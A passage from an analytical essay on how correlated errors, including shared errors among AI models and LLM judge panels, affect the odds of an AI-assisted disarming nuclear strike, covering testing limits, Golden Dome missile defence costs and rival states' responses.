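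The shared error can seem to help or hurt the attacker, depending on what the analyst already knew. An analyst who had the correct 98 per cent average but assumed independence would greatly underestimate the chance of complete success. One who had seen only successful tests and never considered the shared error would put that chance at 96 per cent instead of 86. A planner who extrapolates from tests is more likely to make the second mistake.

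### One AI behind every target list

The target list could become the most important shared error in a strike planned by AI. Suppose one system combines all the attacker's intelligence and decides where the rival's silos, launchers, submarines and bombers are. Call its picture correct if it includes every weapon that could retaliate, in the right place at the time of the attack. If any omission lets at least one weapon survive, then:

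P(all legs fall) = P(picture is correct) × P(all legs fall, given a correct picture)

The second factor cannot exceed one, so the chance of destroying all three legs cannot exceed the chance that the attacker's picture is correct. If the picture has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, and a correct picture gives the attacker an independent 99 per cent chance against each leg, its chance of destroying all three is about 87 per cent. Perfect weapons would raise this only to 90 per cent.

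This ceiling is still higher than the one for an attacker with a separate system for each leg. If three systems each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, all three would be correct only 73 per cent of the time, but all three would be wrong only once in a thousand attacks. A single system with the same 90 per cent chance would be wrong about every leg in one attack in ten if its errors affected all three legs at once, as misjudging the defender's alert might.

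An attacker can tolerate some AI mistakes better than others. If the AI mistakes a decoy for a launcher, the attacker wastes a warhead but can still succeed, whereas if it leaves out a submarine, the disarming strike fails. The risk to the attacker is greatest if the AI's judgements about several legs depend on the same wrong belief.

### Whether several models can check one another

An attacker could ask several AI models to check the target list, which would help most if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using three datasets. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the second contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. In the third, 20 models rated how well the CV matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

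When two models in the set of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In the larger set, where most questions had ten possible answers, the models gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

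Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues then used one model to mark another's answers. The marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

The comparison with random choice probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two models might choose the same one without sharing any particular flaw. But an attacker would still have a problem, because a checker that makes the same mistake won't catch it, whatever the reason.

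Kohli measured how much a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, *r*:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

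With nine models (*k* = 9) and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The test included many sentences that people read differently, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

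Newer models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strongest models (91.5 per cent compared with 93.3).

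The same correlation would greatly weaken a check on the target list. Suppose two AI systems each judge whether a proposed list is complete, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, then when they agree they are right 99 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, that figure falls to 93 per cent. The check still helps, because the attacker can call off the strike when the systems disagree, but it raises the ceiling by three percentage points instead of nine.

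This calculation could be too pessimistic. A map of hidden submarines can be wrong in far more ways than a yes-or-no answer, so two mistaken systems would disagree more often, which would reveal the problem. These studies also used language tasks, and nobody has published a similar test of military target-finding. Target-finding systems might share fewer errors if they used different sensors, or more if they were trained on the same small set of submarine recordings.

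### What an attacker could test in advance

An attacker cannot rehearse the whole strike, because it would have to launch a large part of its missile force at a real opponent, explode many warheads close together and see how the opponent's leaders and crews reacted. It can test parts of the attack, and these tests can reveal serious mistakes. When the United States developed a new warhead for its Minuteman III missiles, the first three tests produced much smaller explosions than the designers had predicted. After a design change, the fourth test succeeded. Without the tests, every missile that carried the warhead would have had the same fault.

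Tests are less useful for ruling out rare failures. If an attacker runs *n* independent tests without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Bunn and Tsipis reported that a new American missile typically had 25 to 30 flight tests. Even 30 successes in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below 10 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 per cent would take about 300 successful tests in a row, which would have cost at least $3 billion at 1983 prices. As calculated in an earlier section, an attacker might need to fail no more than once in 40,000 tries against each silo missile. Confirming that rate would take about 120,000 consecutive successes.

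If every test takes place under the same unrealistic conditions, even hundreds of tests cannot rule out an error that appears only in war. American test missiles flew across the Pacific to Kwajalein, a lagoon with some of the calmest air in the world, whereas an attack on the Soviet Union would have crossed the Arctic. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, but many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Nobody had exposed a missile silo to a real nuclear explosion, so even the United States was unsure how strong its silos were.

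An attacker could test parts of an AI's target list too, by asking the system to find the attacker's own submarines or by comparing the system's predictions with later sightings of enemy launchers. But the attacker's submarines may sound different from the enemy's, and seeing an enemy submarine return to port does not show where it has been. The defender might also save its best decoys for a real crisis.

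Simulation can fill some of these gaps. An attacker can use it to explore thousands of combinations of bad weather, faulty missiles and early warnings, and find out which errors would matter most. Bunn and Tsipis thought simulated flights on the ground were much more useful for estimating how often missiles would fail than for estimating accuracy, because these tests could not reproduce a warhead's return through the atmosphere. A simulation can also contain the same mistake as the plan it is meant to check. If one AI both chooses the targets and builds the simulation, a submarine missing from the target list would probably be missing from the simulation too.

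### Whether a better AI could estimate its own error

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI that claimed to know with 100 per cent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A good AI might avoid this problem by giving an honest probability. Suppose its picture of where the weapons are is correct 90 per cent of the time overall, but the AI can tell that the chance is 99 per cent on two days out of three and 72 per cent on the rest. An attacker that could wait for a 99 per cent day would raise the ceiling on its chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent without any improvement in the AI's average accuracy.

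This is a serious reply, because an attacker chooses when to strike. But the attacker would need evidence that the 99 per cent figure was accurate. By the calculation above, it would need about 300 comparable cases without a mistake, with the right answer known in each. Three hundred daily pictures of the same fleet would not be enough, since one undetected submarine could make them all wrong.

Research on AI panels has the same difficulty. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring how often models share errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which can correct false confidence. An attacker could build such examples for many parts of a disarming strike, such as recognising a launcher in a satellite image, but has none for the whole attack. Better statistics also cannot fully replace independent evidence. Kohli found that established methods of combining the nine models' answers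 closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models had voted independently, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

A very capable attacker might try to make its errors unimportant instead of measuring them. Bunn and Tsipis pointed out that an uncertainty of 10 or 20 per cent hardly matters if a weapon is twice as accurate as it needs to be. AI could provide similar margins by designing better guidance or making extra weapons cheap to build. This would work best against silos and other targets at known locations.

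## What dependence changes for a state deciding whether to strike

The margin an attacker needs depends on how much retaliation it is willing to suffer. The calculations so far have mostly counted a strike as successful only if it eliminates every leg. Strategists disagree about whether partial success is worth having. If it is, dependence between the legs can hurt the attacker instead of helping it.

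### Two views of sufficient success

Winter-Levy described the disagreement in the 80,000 Hours interview. Most academics accept the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, which holds that a nuclear force deters attack if a sizeable part of it would survive. On this view, a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads would fail, because the remaining 90 or so could still devastate the United States. Using AI to raise the share destroyed from 90 to 95 per cent would also be dangerous, because it would frighten the rival without making an attack any more sensible.

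Supporters of damage limitation think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Winter-Levy said the American government has long followed this approach, though fewer academics support it. Its supporters also think it helps even without a war, because American threats to escalate become more credible if a rival believes the United States could limit the damage.

According to Winter-Levy, how much damage is unacceptable is a political question that technology cannot settle. The answer depends on the leaders and the stakes, and is hard to define in advance. An analyst can still work out how dependence affects the odds for any given level of damage.

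### When missile defence can absorb one leg

Suppose a rival has three legs with 100 warheads each, and each leg has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a strike intact and is otherwise destroyed. An average of 30 warheads survive, whether the legs' chances of survival are correlated or independent. The table compares an attacker that must destroy every warhead with one whose missile defences can intercept 100.

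| Link between the legs | Chance that no warheads survive | Chance that at most 100 survive |
|---|---|---|
| No two legs ever survive the same attack | 70% | 100% |
| Independent | 73% | 97% |
| All three survive or fall together | 90% | 90% |

Tightly linked legs give the attacker its best chance of success if it has no defences, but its worst chance if it has them. If the legs are independent, exactly one survives in 24 per cent of attacks, and the defences turn all of those failures into successes. If the legs survive only together, every failed strike leaves 300 warheads, too many for the defences to turn the failure into a success.

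This reversal happens only when the attacker has a better than even chance against each leg. If *p* is that chance and the legs are independent, then:

P(at least two of three legs fall) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success against each leg, the formula for independent outcomes also gives an overall chance of 50 per cent, so perfect correlation makes no difference. If the chance against each leg is 10 per cent, the formula gives 2.8 per cent, while perfect correlation gives 10 per cent. An attacker with poor odds needs several unlikely successes, and correlation makes them more likely to occur together.

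Good missile defences remove most of the difference between one shared breakthrough and three separate ones. The chance of destroying all three legs was 17 per cent with a shared breakthrough and 2 per cent with separate ones. If the attacker can absorb retaliation from any one surviving leg, the chance of a successful strike rises to 22 per cent in the shared case and 18 per cent in the separate case. The gap narrows mainly because a strike becomes much more likely to succeed when the breakthroughs are separate.

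Links between the legs can matter in the same way to an attacker that only wants to limit damage. The victim would probably aim its first warheads at the largest cities, so each later one would add less harm. Suppose 100 warheads would destroy 50 large cities, 200 would destroy 70 and 300 would destroy 80. In the three-leg example without defences, the attacker loses an average of 14 cities if the legs are independent and 8 if they survive or fall together. If defences stop the first 100 warheads, the average falls to 1.4 cities if the legs are independent and 7 if they survive or fall together.

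The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Real legs differ in size and can survive in part. Defences that could absorb 100 warheads could cope with all of China's submarine missiles, but not with Russia's roughly 900 warheads on land-based missiles.
- Defences do not have a fixed capacity. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of a hit, as today's American ones do, and misses are independent, a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100 warheads takes about nine interceptors per warhead, or 900 in total.
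- Some weapons can avoid a shield against ballistic missiles. Winter-Levy mentioned underwater drones released near ports and small nuclear devices smuggled into the country in advance.
- The strike and the defences may share a weakness. If one AI both planned the strike and sorted warheads from decoys, the defences might fail in just the attacks that left a leg intact. If they failed in half of those attacks, the 97 per cent for independent legs would fall to about 85.

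### What Golden Dome could intercept

The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and even a moderate attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026). If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of hitting, misses were independent and there were no decoys, all 44 would have about an even chance of stopping all 12 warheads from one Chinese submarine.

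President Trump's January 2025 order called for a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Pentagon now plans a more modest start, connecting existing systems by 2028 to defend against a decapitation strike or an attack by a rogue state. A version due by 2035 would add technologies such as directed-energy weapons. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, described this plan publicly in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska, some shorter-range batteries and extra protection for Washington and Strategic Command.

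The main independent estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, which put the cost of a system that broadly met Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years, and says outsiders are not costing what he is building. CBO had no official design, so it invented one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists its layers:

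| Layer | Size |
|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 7,800 satellites, able to engage up to ten long-range missiles launched almost together |
| Large ground-based interceptors | 180 at three sites |
| Smaller interceptors covering wide areas | 192 at four sites |
| Regional defences | 35 sites |

CBO concluded that this system could fully engage an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

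The orbital layer needs so many satellites because it attacks missiles while their engines are still burning, which lasts three to five minutes. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation. The satellites have to orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up to reach a missile in time, and at that height they move past the launch site constantly, so only a few are in range at any moment. CBO's design needs 780 satellites for each missile. Pimpale suggests that tens of thousands of orbital interceptors could intercept the missiles that survive a strike. At CBO's ratio, 50,000 of them could engage about 64 missiles launched together. They would cost $1.1 trillion at CBO's price of $22 million each, or $110 billion if AI cut costs tenfold. The attacker would have to replace them every five years or so.

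After a disarming strike, such a shield would have to stop only the surviving weapons, so it might still help despite CBO's warning about a full-scale attack. One Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with about four warheads each. If the orbital layer stopped ten of those missiles, the defender could aim seven large ground-based interceptors at each of the 24 remaining warheads. On paper, the system could therefore stop one submarine's missiles. If four submarines fired together, about 216 warheads would get past the orbital layer, and the two wide-area ground layers would have fewer than two interceptors for each. Decoys would make interception harder in both cases.

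It is uncertain whether anyone will build the orbital layer. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut Trump's $17 billion request for the programme in a draft bill. Guetlein has said he will not pursue interceptors in space if they prove unaffordable, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian article drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon has also dropped SpaceX and several other companies from parts of the competition to develop the interceptors.

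### Who is asking about the odds

The chance that a disarming strike would succeed matters to a leader deciding whether to order one, a rival judging how much to fear one, and a forecaster predicting whether any state will ever be capable of one. Dependence between the legs affects their answers very differently.

The earlier breakthrough example shows why. Each breakthrough has a 20 per cent chance, and the attacker needs either a single breakthrough that works against every leg or a separate one for each leg.

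| Who is asking | Question | One shared breakthrough | Separate breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Will the attacker have the means to defeat all three legs? | 20% | 0.8% |
| Rival that cannot see what the attacker has | Would a strike succeed? | 17% | 2% |
| Leader who has the means to defeat all three legs | Would a strike succeed? | 86% | 86% |

Accounting for dependence changes the forecaster's answer by a factor of 25 and the rival's by a factor of almost nine. It doesn't change the leader's, because once a leader has all the necessary weapons, it no longer matters whether they came from one breakthrough or three. The claim that a disarming strike will always be nearly impossible is a forecast, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent distorts it most.

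Even 86 per cent would probably be too low for the leader. If success is worth *G* and failure costs *L*, both compared with not attacking, a strike is worthwhile only if:

P(success) > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

A leader who thinks failure would be 99 times as bad as success would be good needs a chance of success above 99 per cent to justify a strike. This requires a chance above 99 per cent against each leg. If the chance against each leg is above 99.67 per cent, the overall chance exceeds 99 per cent however the legs are linked. Dependence can therefore change the decision only in the narrow range between those two per-leg figures, as the earlier result for highly capable attackers implies. For a rival that becomes alarmed at a 10 per cent chance of being disarmed, the range is 10 to 70 per cent per leg.

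The leader still has to worry about errors that affect the whole strike, since they cap the chance of success. Political restraint matters too. Winter-Levy pointed out that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack. Pimpale expects this restraint to weaken if very accurate missiles let attackers use much smaller warheads. He thinks such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and states have accepted tens of thousands of deaths in other wars.

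A leader who expects to be attacked might accept much worse odds. Suppose the leader in the three-leg example thinks there is an even chance that the rival will soon launch all 300 of its warheads. Waiting then means facing an average of 150, while striking first leaves an average of 30. Damage limitation is most tempting in this situation. However, a rival preparing to attack would probably have dispersed its forces, making the strike less effective.

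### How a rival might respond to a feared common cause

A rival can respond before a disarming capability exists. Pimpale expects states to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and threaten one another's satellites as soon as they believe AI might undermine their deterrents. CBO similarly warned that Russia and China might add missiles in response to an American missile shield, even though their present forces could overwhelm it.

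If the rival fears a common cause, adding more of the same weapons may not help much. In the shared-breakthrough example, the attacker has a 17 per cent chance of destroying all three legs. A fourth leg exposed to the same breakthrough lowers this only to 16 per cent, while one with the same 27 per cent chance of falling, but unaffected by the breakthrough, lowers it to 5 per cent.

Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed torpedo, could be such a leg. It would travel underwater, where interceptors in space could not stop it, so it would be a good hedge against missile defence. But a breakthrough in ocean sensing might expose it along with the submarines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years, though experts dispute how close it is to deployment. He notes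 that uncrewed weapons could make small nuclear forces more reliable because they would return to base less often, but worries that there would be nobody aboard to use judgement in a crisis.

Dispersal is cheaper and quicker than building a new leg. A state can send its launchers out of their garrisons, add decoys or have crews drive faster. These measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. But Winter-Levy warned that driving nuclear missiles around faster and cutting radio traffic to avoid interception both make accidents more likely.

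Delegating launch authority or relying on launch on warning could also preserve the rival's ability to retaliate, but both make a mistaken nuclear launch more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack to his superiors. Horowitz fears that an officer who trusted an AI system too much would be less likely to question it.

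The rival's view of dependence can determine whether these risks seem worth taking. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker will ever attempt a disarming strike, whatever the odds of success. If it fears one shared breakthrough, it puts its chance of being disarmed at 17 per cent of 5 per cent, or just under 0.9 per cent. If it believes the breakthroughs are separate, it puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. A launch-on-warning policy that removed this danger but added a 0.5 per cent risk of accidental nuclear war would look worthwhile in the first case and reckless in the second.

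Horowitz argues more generally that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. He admits that there is little evidence yet, because states have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. He also sees reason for optimism, because armed forces want their weapons to work and want to keep control of them. He therefore thinks full automation of warning or launch is unlikely, although a state that felt truly at risk of decapitation might be more tempted.

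The most dangerous response would be for the rival to strike first because it feared losing its weapons. That fear could give the state considering a strike more reason to expect an attack and to accept worse odds for its own strike.

A treaty could address the common cause directly. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. He doubts the leading state would agree, because he thinks only the weaker side would gain, but the leader would also benefit if its rival felt safe enough not to launch on warning. Horowitz thinks the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and cites their 2024 agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.
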